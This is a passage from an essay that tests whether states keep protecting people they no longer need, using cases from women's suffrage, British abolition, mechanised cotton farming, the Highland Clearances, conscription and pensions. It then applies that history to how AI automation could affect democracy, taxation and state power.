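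Teele's argument helps explain timing, but politicians could have made the same calculation in 1850, and almost none did. Somebody first had to make women's suffrage a serious proposal and give parties some idea of how women might vote. DuBois writes in *Woman Suffrage and the Left* that in the overwhelming majority of cases, a women's movement demanded the vote before women won it, and that these movements deliberately worked across borders. In the United States, suffragists won significant voting rights in 29 states before the national amendment. In *How Movements Win*, McCammon, Campbell and colleagues attribute these victories partly to the movements' own resources and arguments, and partly to "gendered opportunities", meaning changes in relations between men and women that made lawmakers more receptive.

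### Copying neighbours and winners

In *The Changing Logic of Political Citizenship* (1997), the sociologists Francisco Ramirez, Yasemin Soysal and Suzanne Shanahan tested imitation directly, using 133 countries between 1890 and 1990. Their method, event-history analysis, estimates how likely a country that has not yet enfranchised women is to do so in a given year. In simplified form,

log-odds of adoption = *a* + *b* × *Home* + *c* × *Abroad*,

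where *Home* stands for conditions inside the country, such as its own political organisations, and *Abroad* for its international links and what other countries have done. They found that *b* shrank over the twentieth century while *c* grew. To see how much imitation can matter, suppose that a country has a 4 per cent chance of acting in a given year, and that each neighbour that has recently acted raises the odds by half. With three such neighbours its chance would be about 12 per cent, even if nothing had changed at home.

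This is good evidence that states adopted women's suffrage because it had become a normal part of being a state, but weaker evidence that imitation makes governments responsive. Many countries that became independent after 1945 gave men and women the vote together in their first constitutions, and some soon held elections with only one party. Rulers in those one-party states risked little by adopting women's suffrage, because the votes could not remove them.

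Countries also copy whoever is winning. In *Aftershocks* (2017), the political scientist Seva Gunitsky links the twentieth century's waves of regime change to sudden shifts in power among the strongest states. Democracies won the First World War, and most of the new states of central and eastern Europe began as democracies. The Great Depression then discredited the democracies while Germany recovered, and fascism spread. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union each spread their own system. The Soviet collapse brought another democratic wave, which reached many African countries that had depended on one of the superpowers. Gunitsky thinks great powers spread their institutions by force and by changing what their clients gain from trade and aid, as well as by example.

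Using data going back to the early nineteenth century, Carles Boix (2011) found that richer countries were more likely to become democratic, but that much depended on which great powers dominated and what they wanted. During the Cold War, the American government felt pressure over civil rights at home while supporting friendly dictators abroad.

These waves are a serious problem for any account based only on each state's need for its own citizens, since the need for workers and soldiers can't have changed in dozens of countries at once in 1989. But they don't show that imitation favours ordinary people. Governments copied one another as eagerly in the 1930s as in the 1990s, and people lost rights as a result.

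### Rulers who miscalculated

The theories of need and fear both assume that rulers know what they are doing when they concede. Treisman (2020), in *Democracy by mistake*, doubts this. He examined 270 episodes of democratisation between 1800 and 2015, wrote an account of each, and judged whether each of five theories of deliberate choice fitted the evidence. He also looked for mistakes, which he defined as choices that left the regime less likely to survive than some feasible alternative. The table gives the average across his eight definitions of democratisation. An episode can appear in more than one row.

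| Explanation | Share of episodes it probably fits |
|---|---|
| Rulers gave rights to motivate people to fight | 5% |
| Rulers gave rights to prevent revolution, as a promise of redistribution | 5% |
| One party wanted new voters against a rival | 5% |
| Reformers wanted less patronage | 2% |
| Deadlocked groups compromised | 16% |
| Rulers made at least one mistake that helped bring democracy | 74% |

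General Leopoldo Galtieri of Argentina, for example, was determined not to hold elections. In 1982 he invaded the Falkland Islands, a British territory, thinking Britain would almost certainly not fight. Britain fought and won, and the defeat split Argentina's armed forces and ended his rule. Chile's dictator, Augusto Pinochet, held a referendum in 1988 because he was sure he would win.

Only about 5 per cent of the episodes fit the bargain in which rulers trade rights for military service, which counts against the most direct version of the dependence claim. Fear of revolution scores low partly because Treisman's test is strict. Historians mention mass unrest before 75 to 84 per cent of the episodes, but he also required that the ruler conceded to prevent a revolution and that redistribution followed. Many rulers instead refused to concede and fell.

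Treisman studied only episodes that ended in democratisation. Dictators who survive also make mistakes, but we can't learn how often from his data. In hindsight, it is easy to find a mistake in almost any fallen ruler's record, though a second coder who read the sources for 14 episodes mostly agreed with him. A mistake also brings down a ruler only if somebody takes advantage of it. Galtieri fell after his defeat because other officers turned against him and crowds came out to protest, so a ruler's dependence on other people may determine how much his mistakes harm him. Treisman's evidence explains when regimes fell better than it explains why democracies replaced them. He also left women's suffrage out of his definitions because he thought it had different causes.

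### A profitable trade

British abolition is a harder test of ideas than women's suffrage because it cost Britain a lot of money. Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807, voted in 1833 to free the slaves in the Caribbean, and spent decades trying to stop other countries' slave ships.

The best-known economic explanation comes from *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) by the historian Eric Williams. Williams argued that profits from slavery had helped finance British industry, but that the Caribbean colonies were in decline after American independence. Industrialists then wanted free trade and cheap sugar, which the planters' protected market prevented. In his account, Britain ended slavery when its economy no longer needed it.

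Seymour Drescher's *Econocide* (1977) argued against the idea that Britain's slave economy was in decline. His trade figures showed that the slave trade was still profitable when Parliament banned it and that the slave colonies were growing. British ships carried 52 per cent of the slaves transported between 1791 and 1805, and in 1805–06 British colonies produced 55 per cent of the world's sugar. The Caribbean's share of Britain's overseas trade peaked at 21 per cent while Parliament was debating abolition.

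In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, Kaufmann and Pape (1999) estimate that Britain's abolition campaign cost about 1.8 per cent of its national income a year for 60 years, and that Britain lost about 5,000 lives, mostly to disease. By comparison, rich countries' untied development aid averaged 0.23 per cent of national income in the late twentieth century. Naval patrols, compensation to slave owners and lost customs revenue account for only 0.22 percentage points of the total. The rest is lost business and higher sugar prices, so the estimate depends heavily on how much British trade would have grown if the colonies had kept importing slaves. British sugar production in the Caribbean fell by nearly a quarter in the 35 years after 1807, while production in competing slave economies more than tripled.

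People at the time knew that abolition would be expensive. In 1789, a group of 769 Sheffield cutlers told Parliament that they expected to lose exports to Africa but still wanted the slave trade banned.

Most historians now reject Williams's claim that the colonies were declining before 1807, but other parts of his argument have held up better. Stephan Heblich, Stephen Redding and Hans-Joachim Voth (2022) found that the parts of Britain with more slaveholding wealth industrialised faster. A glut of sugar around 1807 also made a ban on importing slaves less alarming to some planters. And Britons sometimes put price before principle. In 1846 Parliament began to remove the extra duty on foreign sugar, which increased demand for slaves in Brazil and Cuba, and British mills went on spinning slave-grown American cotton. Williams was right that economic interests limited what abolitionists could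 win, even if the people with those interests didn't want abolition.

Neither account supports the dependence claim. If Williams is right, the slaves gained their freedom when Britain needed them less. If Drescher is right, Britain gave up a trade it still profited from, and the people it stopped enslaving had no way to force it to.

### A minority that could decide elections

Disapproval of slavery did not end it. Kaufmann and Pape report that most Britons had long considered slavery immoral by the mid-eighteenth century, but that before the 1780s no sizeable group wanted the government to act against the slave trade or slavery overseas. Christopher Leslie Brown, a historian of the abolition movement, similarly says in Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change* that people heard about the slave ships, said they were horrified, and did nothing.

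Religious Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England, supplied most of the abolition campaign's organisation and money. Many thought God would punish Britain for slavery. They also associated the planters with the bishops and aristocrats who barred Dissenters from universities and public offices, so they saw abolition as part of reforming their own country. By 1792 the campaign had sent Parliament 519 petitions with about 390,000 signatures.

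The Commons voted for abolition that year, but the Lords delayed it. Then the French Revolution turned more violent, and for over a decade conservatives resisted almost any reform as a step towards revolution at home. Fear of revolt therefore held abolition back when that fear was strongest, and Parliament passed the ban only after the fear had faded and a new government had taken office in 1806. Committed abolitionists held only about 30 seats in the Commons, but the slave traders and planters had about as few reliable supporters. Conservatives found abolition easier to concede than a wider franchise because it took little power from them at home.

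By 1833 the abolitionists could put electoral pressure on Parliament as well as petition it. The Reform Act had given many Dissenters the vote, and Dissenters made up about 21 per cent of the electorate. Anti-slavery societies published lists of candidates who had promised to support emancipation, and at least 140 of those candidates won seats in 1832. A slave revolt in Jamaica in 1831 also made slavery look more dangerous to keep. The planters killed hundreds of people and burned chapels in response, which outraged Dissenters further.

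Later governments kept up the campaign against foreign slave ships because it was risky to annoy Dissenting voters. In the elections between 1835 and 1857, the two main parties' vote shares differed by 4 to 16 percentage points. If one Dissenting voter in five had switched parties, the gap would have changed by about 8 points. The government fell in 1841 after 33 of its own members deserted it over a plan to admit more slave-grown sugar. An attempt to withdraw the African patrols failed in 1850. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) reports that Gwee and Tan studied the votes on ending the patrols and found that ideology best explained support for keeping them. Kaufmann and Pape put more weight on members' fear of losing Dissenters' votes at the next election. Both explanations could be true, since voters who cared about slavery would tend to elect members who did too.

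Imitation played almost no part in Britain's decision. Kaufmann and Pape find that foreign activists had little influence after the earliest years, and that links with France harmed the British movement. Britain then spread abolition largely by force. In 1850 its warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships, and Brazil soon agreed to enforce its ban on the trade.

Ideas have sometimes succeeded without a powerful organisation behind them. France freed its colonial slaves in 1848 because revolutionaries who opposed slavery had suddenly come to power, and Kaufmann and Pape give French anti-slavery societies little of the credit. The founders of new states after 1945 could give women the vote without a long fight. In these cases, the people who held the belief already controlled the government, or they gave up very little by granting the right. Where a senate, a party or a group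 of property owners stood to lose, reformers usually needed organised supporters who could unseat politicians.

Those supporters don't have to be the people who gain the right, but it matters who they are. Enslaved people had no votes in 1833, and slave owners had friends in both parties. Parliament gave the owners £20 million in compensation and the enslaved people nothing. It also made most of the freed people keep working for their former owners as "apprentices", until another round of petitions ended the arrangement in 1838.

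## What happened when states came to need people less

British planters still depended on enslaved workers when Parliament freed them, but the forecast about AI concerns people who have lost their usefulness. This has already happened to millions of farm workers because of machines and to conscripts because of changes in warfare. Most people in rich countries also now live for many years after they stop working.

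### Cotton pickers

Many Southern planters gave workers they trusted credit, housing, help in illness and old age, and protection from violence. Alston and Ferrie (1996), in *Paternalism in agricultural labor contracts in the U.S. South*, call this arrangement paternalism. In return, the workers needed less supervision and were less likely to leave before the harvest. The planters' protection was valuable because black workers had few rights they could enforce, so planters had a reason to keep those rights limited.

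A government pension would have competed with the help planters gave their workers. *Labor Costs, Paternalism, and Loyalty in Southern Agriculture* (1985) argues that southern members of Congress resisted federal welfare in the 1930s to keep farm workers cheap and dependent. The Social Security Act of 1935 excluded farm workers from both old-age and unemployment insurance. Southern states were also less generous with the aid they controlled themselves. In 1934, those with a program for poor mothers paid an average of $19.68 per recipient, compared with $25.82 elsewhere.

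Mechanical pickers then made most of these workers unnecessary. Machines harvested 42 per cent of the South's cotton in 1960 and nearly all of it by the end of the decade. The owners of one Arkansas plantation said that mechanising cut their workforce from 10,000 to 100, with almost all of the drop in a single year. In *Southern Paternalism and the American Welfare State*, Alston and Ferrie (1999) argue that planters then had much less reason to fight federal welfare programmes, and their allies in Congress let the programmes pass. Planters could even gain if taxpayers supported the people whom plantations no longer employed. On this account, the services available to these workers grew as the need for their labour fell, which is the reverse of what the dependence claim predicts.

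The timing fits only partly. The historian J. Morgan Kousser, who reviewed *Southern Paternalism and the American Welfare State* for the Independent Institute, notes that Congress brought farm workers under Social Security in 1950, 1954 and 1956, before the mechanical cotton picker was in wide use. By 1965 nearly 40 per cent of black adults in the South had registered to vote, and its cities were growing, so southern politicians had to please people other than planters. Kousser also wants direct evidence of what members of Congress were thinking. The economist William Collins, in another review, finds the book's logic convincing but says paternalism is very hard to measure.

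Planters may also have adopted machines partly because workers' prospects had improved. *Lay Down the Shovel and Hoe* (Jerome, 2020) describes planters in the Mississippi Delta turning to machines after so many black workers left that labour became expensive. *Creating and Maintaining the Plantation World in the Mississippi Delta* (In These Times) attributes further mechanisation in the 1960s to minimum wage laws.

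Scholars disagree about whether most cotton pickers left for better jobs or lost the ones they had. Willis Peterson and Yoav Kislev attributed 79 per cent of the decline in hand-picking to higher factory wages. But if better jobs had been the main cause, growers should have had to pay the remaining pickers more. *Better Opportunities or Worse?* (Grove and Heinicke, 2003) reports that real pay for picking fell by 31 per cent between 1949 and 1964. This study of 12 states concludes that the main cause was growers' falling demand for labour, which resulted from machines and from federal programmes that limited cotton planting or paid farmers to plant less. The government subsidised the research that mechanised cotton, but proposals to retrain the workers or help them move never became law.

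*The Man Don't Need Me Anymore*, a chapter of *You Can't Eat Freedom*, argues that the South's welfare and development policies encouraged black people to leave, both to avoid the cost of supporting them and to reduce their voting power. In the winter of 1962–63, while civil rights workers were registering voters in Leflore County, Mississippi, local officials stopped handing out federal surplus food to about 20,000 people. Elsewhere in the Delta, according to *In These Times*, local elites let black families have federal aid when there was no field work and withdrew it when there was.

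National politicians eventually did more. Doctors who visited the Mississippi Delta in 1967 reported severe hunger among children, and by the mid-1970s Congress had extended food stamps to the whole country. By then black Southerners could vote, and so could the millions who had moved north. Federal aid grew after the planters had stopped needing workers, but many families had already lost their homes and work without any help.

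### Landlords with tractors

Some landlords oppose democracy because they need workers, and this need raises their expected loss *R* in the earlier formula. Suppose, with invented numbers, that democracy would cost a landlord 60 a year in higher wages and 20 in taxes, while repression costs him 50. He resists democracy because it would cost him 80 in total. If he buys machines and dismisses his workers, democracy would cost him only the 20 in taxes, so he can accept it. He would resist again if the dismissed workers could vote for benefits that raised his taxes above 50. Southern planters faced less of this risk because taxpayers all over the country shared the cost of federal welfare.

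In *Lord, Peasant … and Tractor?* (2020), David Samuels and Henry Thomson test whether countries became more democratic as farms mechanised. They collected figures on tractors between 1930 and 2009, mostly from 1960 onwards, and compared each country with its own past. In simplified form,

*D* = the country's usual level + *b* × ln(*Tractors*) + other terms,

where *D* is a democracy score from 0 to 100 and *Tractors* is the number per hectare of arable land five years earlier. An increase of one standard deviation in the logged number of tractors was associated with a score 16 points higher. The estimate fell by about 40 per cent when they allowed for income and for how many neighbouring countries were democratic.

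Tractors and democracy both spread widely in the late twentieth century, so they could have risen together by coincidence. When Samuels and Thomson allowed for changes that affected every country in the same year, the link remained significant for their main measure of democracy, but not for two others. They call their evidence preliminary and correlational. They have no direct data on what landlords wanted, so the results can't show that landlords changed their minds.

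Even if the theory is right, farm workers can expect little benefit on the farm. Samuels and Thomson think mechanisation helps democracy partly because it leaves these workers too weak for landlords to fear. In Malaysia, machines harvested none of the rice in 1970 and over 80 per cent of it in 1980. Landlords cut advance pay, stopped providing midday meals and harvest feasts, and pushed tenants off the land. The coalition governing Malaysia at the time stayed in power until 2018.

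### The Highland Clearances

Tenants in the Scottish Highlands lost their usefulness to clan chiefs a century earlier, when almost none of them could vote. The chiefs had once valued them as fighting men. After the government defeated the Jacobite rising of 1745–46, it took away the chiefs' private courts and military powers, and the chiefs increasingly treated their land as a source of rent. Sheep farmers would pay more rent for the inland glens than the existing tenants paid. Between about 1807 and 1821, agents of the Sutherland estate evicted several thousand people and moved many of them to small plots on the coast.

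At first, landlords still had uses for the people they moved. The army wanted recruits for the wars with France, and some landlords promised land to families whose sons enlisted. On the west coast and islands, tenants gathered seaweed and burned it to produce kelp, which was used to make soap and glass. Landlords wanted to keep these workers, so they supported an 1803 law on passenger ships that made emigration more expensive. The law was also meant to protect passengers from the terrible conditions on the ships.

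Kelp prices collapsed after the wars, and potato blight destroyed the tenants' main food in 1846. Landlords who had tried to keep people from leaving now paid for their passage. In 1851 John Gordon of Cluny shipped about 1,700 people from his Hebridean estates to Canada, some of them by force, according to witnesses. The poor law of 1845 had given landlords another reason to evict people, because landlords paid much of the local tax that supported the destitute.

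The Clearances are the best historical support for the fear that people who are no longer useful will lose their protection. Private landlords made the decisions, but the courts authorised the evictions and police or soldiers sometimes enforced them. Before 1832, fewer than 5,000 men in Scotland could vote in parliamentary elections.

The remaining small tenants, called crofters, did much better in the 1880s without becoming more useful. A landlord who could rent the land for sheep or deer hunting still had no great need of them. But crofters refused to pay rent, occupied grazing land and fought police on Skye. The government set up a royal commission in 1883, and the next year's Reform Act gave many crofters the vote. Candidates who supported them won several Highland seats in 1885, and the Crofters Act of 1886 protected most crofters from eviction and let a commission set fair rents. The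 rent strikes had given crofters some economic leverage, since landlords still wanted the money, and the government feared unrest like Ireland's.

### After the mass army

In *Forged Through Fire* (2016), the political scientists John Ferejohn and Frances Rosenbluth argue that elites shared power when they needed many people to fight for them. They warn that governments that rely on small professional forces and expensive weapons lose this reason to keep the support of ordinary people.

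So far, states that ended conscription have not cut back voting rights. Britain stopped calling men up in 1960 and nine years later lowered the voting age from 21 to 18, giving the vote to young people it no longer conscripted. The United States lowered its voting age in 1971 on the argument that men old enough to fight were old enough to vote, and kept it there after the draft ended in 1973. France and Germany also kept universal suffrage when they suspended conscription. These cases cover only a few decades, but they count against the claim that the vote depends directly on military service.

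Public social spending has not fallen either. Across the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), it rose from about 15 per cent of national income in 1980 to about 21 per cent in recent years. Much of the increase went on pensions and health care for ageing populations, so the total can rise even when other people's benefits are cut. In 1996, for instance, the United States ended poor families' right to federal cash assistance.

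Taxes on the rich fit Ferejohn and Rosenbluth's warning better. In the Freeman Spogli Institute interview *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs*, the political scientist Kenneth Scheve says that no country's top income tax rate exceeded 10 per cent before 1914. In countries that mobilised mass armies, some top rates passed 70 per cent during or just after the First World War and 90 per cent in the Second. Michigan Radio reports that the top American rate rose from 7 to 77 per cent during the First World War, and that extending the vote had barely affected top rates across the 20 countries Scheve and David Stasavage studied.

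*The Conscription of Wealth* (Scheve and Stasavage 2010) explains higher taxes on the rich as compensation for conscription. If the state forced poor men to risk their lives, supporters of these taxes could argue that the rich should at least pay more. The need for money explains the taxes less well, because the countries most short of money didn't tax the rich most heavily. Democracies also raised these taxes more than other states did in response to mass mobilisation. In this account, the state's need for soldiers led to higher taxes on the rich because voters considered them fair, and soldiers did not have to threaten to stop fighting.

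Top rates later fell a long way, but not as soon as conscription ended. Britain's top rate on earnings was still 83 per cent in 1979 but had fallen to 40 per cent by 1988. The United States cut its top rate from 91 to 70 per cent in 1964 and 1965, just before it drafted large numbers of men for Vietnam, and had cut it to 28 per cent by 1988. EuropeNow's review of Scheve and Stasavage's *Taxing the Rich* says supporters of these taxes lost ground as memories of the world wars faded. That could explain the delay, but so could new economic ideas and the greater ease of moving money abroad. Scheve doesn't expect such high rates to return, because he thinks future wars will rely on drones and professional soldiers.

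### Conscription returns

Several European governments have since decided they need conscripts again. Lithuania brought back conscription in 2015, Sweden in 2017 and Latvia in 2024. Croatia's parliament voted in October 2025 to restore two months of compulsory training for young men. Denmark began including women in its draft lottery in 2025, 110 years after they won the vote, and decided to lengthen service from four months to 11.

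Germany has not made military service compulsory. Under a law that took effect in January 2026, men born in 2008 or later must answer a questionnaire about their fitness and willingness to serve. The army offers volunteers about €2,600 a month before tax, and the government would need another vote in parliament to conscript anyone. France chose paid voluntary service lasting ten months.

Germany's higher pay fits the claim that states serve citizens because they need them, since the government is offering more to people it wants and cannot easily force to serve. But we can't learn from these countries whether conscription leads to the vote, because nearly all their conscripts can already vote. Most of these countries also need far fewer soldiers than they did in 1914. Sweden, for example, takes fewer than one in ten of each year's 18-year-olds.

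### Why pensioners do so well

States spend more on pensions than a simple theory of economic need would predict. OECD countries spend an average of about 8 per cent of national income on public pensions, considerably more than on schools and universities. Italy spends about 16 per cent. Retired people still pay taxes and often care for grandchildren, but states could collect sales taxes from them without paying such large pensions.

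Older people's votes help explain this. They vote more than younger people in most rich democracies, and their dependence on pensions gives them a clear reason to punish politicians who cut them. In May 1981 the Reagan administration proposed sharp cuts in benefits for Americans who retired early, and the Senate rejected the idea 96 to 0. Two years later Congress raised the retirement age, but only for people decades away from it. The political scientist Andrea Campbell argues in *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) that Social Security itself made older Americans more politically active by giving them income, free time and a benefit to defend.

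Votes can't be the whole explanation, because dictatorships pay pensions too. Casey Mulligan, Ricard Gil and Xavier Sala-i-Martin reported in 2004 that democracies spent about as much on pensions as otherwise similar countries without free elections. Pensions also please workers, whom the state still needs. A worker who expects a pension has a reason to keep paying contributions, and he may not have to support his own parents. Most workers expect to grow old, whereas no planter expected to become a sharecropper. Many people also think of a pension as something they earned by working, even when current taxpayers fund it.

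### Protection and abandonment

The vote separates the groups that kept protection from those that lost it better than usefulness does.

| Group | Could they vote? | Organisation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highland tenants, 1807–1851 | Almost none | Little beyond local resistance | Eviction, often followed by emigration |
| Crofters, 1880s | Many, from 1885 | Rent strikes and a land league | Legal protection from eviction |
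| Black farm workers, 1949–1964 | A minority | Growing, but under attack | Lost work with no retraining |
| Pensioners in rich democracies | Nearly all | Strong | Large public pensions |

These groups lived in different centuries under states with very different budgets, so the table can't prove that the vote caused the difference. The crofters are the closest comparison, because they lived in the same region as the tenants landlords had evicted earlier. But they gained the vote, an organisation and public sympathy within a few years, so we can't separate the effects.

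Having somewhere else to go helped people survive, but it gave them little bargaining power once nobody wanted them to stay. Landlords worried about emigration when they needed labour, but when they didn't, a ship to Canada was a cheap way to get rid of people. Black Southerners gained more from leaving, because they could vote in the North.

Votes and organisation are also less useful when a state runs out of money. Greek pensioners had both, but Greece cut their pensions repeatedly after 2010 because it could no longer borrow at affordable rates and its creditors demanded savings.

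In all these cases, states still needed other people, and some of those people helped the ones states no longer needed. Northern workers and taxpayers helped pay for food stamps in Mississippi. Working-age people fund most public pensions and sometimes strike to defend them. In 2023 French workers stopped trains and refineries to oppose raising the minimum pension age from 62 to 64. The government made the change anyway, but parliament suspended it in December 2025.

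## How far the historical pattern carries over to AI

French workers could stop trains and refineries because France still needed people to run them. If machines did most of the work, as well as the fighting and policing, people might lose that power. Writers on AI disagree about whether votes would protect people who had nothing else to bargain with.

### Owners and voters

In *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026), the philosopher Goldstein and the law professor Salib think democracy would hold up well. They argue that Kulveit and colleagues misapply the history of oil states, noting that Beblawi's definition of a rentier state requires rents from abroad. If private citizens owned the AI systems, the government would have to tax those owners, who could refuse to pay or threaten to shut down production, much as workers can strike.

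The definition is right, but the reason behind it matters more. Domestic rent usually depends on a productive economy in which many people take part. If a few data centres produced most of a country's income, the rent would be domestic, but the government might need to deal with only a handful of owners to collect it. Those owners would also have the power to shut down production. Lenders had that kind of power over the government in eighteenth-century England, but ordinary people who paid tax on their beer did not.

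Goldstein and Salib also argue that elected leaders would serve voters no matter what the voters contributed. They rely on selectorate theory, set out in 2003 by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues. The selectorate is everyone with a role in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support is enough to keep the leader in power. An elected president needs about half the voters, while a dictator may need only some generals and officials. Both can reward their coalitions with private goods, such as cash, or public goods that benefit everyone, such as roads.

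Let *R* be the money a leader can spend, *W* the size of his winning coalition, and *v* what each person would gain if he spent it all on public goods. He does better with public goods when

*v* > *R* / *W*.

Suppose a country has a million voters and a budget of £300 million, which could buy public goods, such as roads, worth £900 to each person. A dictator who needs the support of 1,000 officers can pay them £300,000 each, so he doesn't build the roads. A president who needs the support of 500,001 voters could pay them only about £600 each, so she builds the roads. She would have the same reason to build them even if the voters didn't work, fight or pay taxes.

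However, the calculation holds the size of the coalition fixed. A leader who can get by with fewer supporters has more to spend on each of them and on himself, so he has a reason to make elections less fair or cancel them. Leaders have held back partly because it is hard to rule people who refuse to cooperate, and the dispute is about whether AI would make it easier.

Great wealth might weaken leaders' incentive to provide public goods in the far future, though Goldstein and Salib see no obvious reason why that incentive would weaken. If AI raised the budget in the example to £3 billion, the president could pay each supporter nearly £6,000. If extra roads and parks were worth only £4,000 to each person, she would do better to pay her supporters and leave the other half of the country with nothing.

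### Who owns the machines

Goldstein and Salib accept that politics could look very different depending on who owns the AI. If one private company owned all of it, they think voters could easily seize the company or tax it heavily, because its owners would be a tiny minority. As evidence, they say tax rates on the highest earners have stayed high in liberal societies. But Britain and the United States had cut their top rates steeply by 1988, even though the rich were still a small minority of voters.

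Owners can also use their money to influence politicians. Boix (2021) reports in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy* that the richest 0.01 per cent of American households gave 10 to 15 per cent of federal campaign contributions until the early 1990s, but 40 per cent in 2012. If voters did seize the company, the state would own the AI, much as governments came to own oil when they nationalised it.

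Goldstein and Salib's reply is weakest when the state owns the AI systems, because the government could then collect the income without taxing anyone. Elections alone would have to restrain it. Goldstein and Salib point to Norway, where the state depended on voters' consent and on private companies to extract the oil. But Norway also kept taxing wages. Oil has rarely destroyed an established democracy, although few democracies have relied on it for nearly all their revenue.

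Many countries will probably buy AI from foreign firms. If those firms' systems replaced local workers, the government would lose taxes on wages while the profits went abroad. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), a paper on taxing the use of AI, points out that multinational companies already shift profits to low-tax countries. Voters could still remove the government, but they couldn't make it share money it had no way to collect.

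A country that sold computing power to foreign customers might have the opposite problem. If its government owned the data centres and few local people worked in them, it would meet all of Beblawi's conditions for a rentier state.

### Two forecasts for democracy

Von Knebel (2026) makes the more pessimistic forecast in *Tearing at the Seams?*, a review of research on why democracies arose and lasted. He finds that elites shared power because growth had narrowed inequality and because they needed large civilian armies and educated workers. Democracies then lasted because they tended to be richer, win wars and make better decisions. He thinks automation threatens most of these advantages. He considers the advantage in decision-making the most likely to disappear, because AI could help a central government process the amounts of information that overwhelmed Soviet planners.

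The historical cases support only part of this account. Von Knebel focuses on transitions that rulers started or helped, which leaves out revolutions. He also doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause of democracy, partly because countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. But gun ownership is a poor measure of that fear. English labourers alarmed voters in 1830 by burning haystacks, and foreign revolutions led to reforms in countries whose own people had no new weapons.

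Boix expects the result to depend on how much AI automates and where. Under what he calls quasi-automation, AI replaces everyone except highly skilled workers. In 2021 he thought this was the most likely outcome. Under full automation, production needs no labour, and the income from it goes to the owners of capital. Rich countries could gain from either kind, because companies would no longer need to put factories where wages are low. Poorer countries could lose those factories, along with the growth that has helped democracies survive.

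In rich democracies, Boix expects elections to correct much of the damage, because politicians who ignore angry voters lose office. He reports that none of the 69 democratic breakdowns between 1800 and 2007 happened in a country with an income above $10,000 per person, in 1996 dollars. This is encouraging, but every rich democracy in those data still needed most of its people to work. Boix himself expects support for spending on everybody's education to weaken, because companies that hire only a fraction of the workforce have less reason to back it and voters with no prospect of a good job may prefer cash to training.

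Boix and von Knebel also disagree about whether AI wealth will be easy to move. Boix thinks digital know-how can go almost anywhere, so its owners can escape high taxes and will tolerate democracy. Von Knebel worries that computing power and data will resemble oil reserves, which can't be moved. Either possibility weakens part of the optimistic case. If owners can move their wealth, voters can't redistribute much of it, though Goldstein and Salib expect them to. If owners can't move it, voters can tax it, but owners have more reason to oppose elections.

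### Taxes

AI could make governments less dependent on ordinary taxpayers by shifting income from wages to the owners of machines, but this has not happened on a scale that would end that dependence. Across the OECD, personal income taxes and social security contributions bring in about half of tax revenue, and corporate income taxes about an eighth. In the United States, individual income and payroll taxes supply more than four-fifths of federal revenue. Some of the income tax falls on dividends and other returns to capital, so these figures slightly overstate how much governments depend on taxing work.

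Wages were losing ground before modern AI. Boix reports that labour's share of American national income fell from about 64 per cent in the postwar decades to 58 per cent later. A formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, which Irwin and colleagues quote, shows how a larger shift would limit taxes on work. The most a government can raise from these taxes, as a share of national income, is

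(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)),

where α is capital's share of income and ε measures how strongly the taxable income from work responds to taxation. The table uses an invented value of 0.5 for ε.

| Capital's share of income | Most that taxes on work could raise |
|---|---|
| 40% | 46% of national income |
| 80% | 18% |
| 95% | 5% |

A government could lose much of this revenue even if nobody lost a job. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models an economy in which everyone remains employed while tasks move from people to machines. The state's dependence on workers could therefore fall sharply without showing up in employment figures.

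Venezuela after 1958 is probably the closest historical case for a rich democracy. Oil first reduced conflict over taxes and later helped a president govern without the rich. But Venezuela's oil industry never replaced the rest of its workforce.

### Soldiers

To replace soldiers, machines would have to hold ground, move supplies and repair one another, as well as kill. In Ukraine, drones already cause most of the casualties, and in December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade said it had attacked Russian positions using only ground robots and drones. Yet Ukraine lowered its minimum age for mobilisation from 27 to 25 that year, and in January 2025 President Volodymyr Zelensky said its forces numbered 880,000. The European governments that have brought back conscription evidently still expect to need soldiers.

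The price of weapons may matter as much as how many people use them. The Intelligence Curse compares bronze, which was scarce and equipped a small elite in chariots, with iron, which later equipped whole armies. Cheap drones might likewise give many people military power, while weapons that depended on a few expensive AI systems would concentrate it. But cheap weapons don't reliably bring democracy. Foot soldiers with pikes and guns had ended the dominance of European cavalry by about 1500, yet most European men did not get the vote for at least another three centuries.

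The closest precedent is the end of mass conscription after about 1970, when no large democracy took back the vote. But those states still needed their former conscripts as workers and taxpayers.

### Workers

States would stop needing workers altogether only if AI could do nearly everything people are paid to do. So far it has mainly changed the prospects of particular groups. Irwin and colleagues cite 2025 research by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and others, who found that jobs exposed to AI had become harder to get for people starting out, but not for experienced workers. Unemployment across the OECD stayed near 5 per cent in 2025, which is low by historical standards.

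Even if machines were better at every task, human work would not necessarily be worthless. Goldstein and Salib explain that wages could depend on what else the machines could be doing. Suppose a machine earns £1,000 an hour designing drugs and could do an hour of a cleaner's work in six minutes. Using it to clean would cost its owner £100 in lost drug research, so the owner would gain by paying a cleaner anything less than £100 for the hour. If the drug research ran out and the machine's time was worth only £10 an hour, a cleaner could earn at most £1 an hour. People could also lose if machines competed with them for scarce land or energy.

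Workers also supply savings, which is one reason owners of machines might still need them. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models an economy in which investment in automation draws on workers' savings until automated production can pay for its own expansion, a point it calls "breakaway". The paper presents breakaway as a possibility, but doesn't show that any economy is near it.

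Southern cotton pickers are the nearest precedent, since machines replaced them within about two decades. Many moved to cities where employers needed workers, some before the machines arrived and some after. If AI replaced office workers and robots replaced factory workers at about the same time, the displaced workers might have no such place to go.

### Enforcers

A ruler can do without human enforcers only if machines can find his opponents, arrest them and keep control afterwards. Machines have improved most at finding people. Boix reports that China had 176 million surveillance cameras by 2017, many of which could record a passer-by's features as data. Better information lets a government arrest a few organisers instead of attacking a crowd, which costs less and angers fewer people. But people still have to make the arrests, and China still employs about two million police officers.

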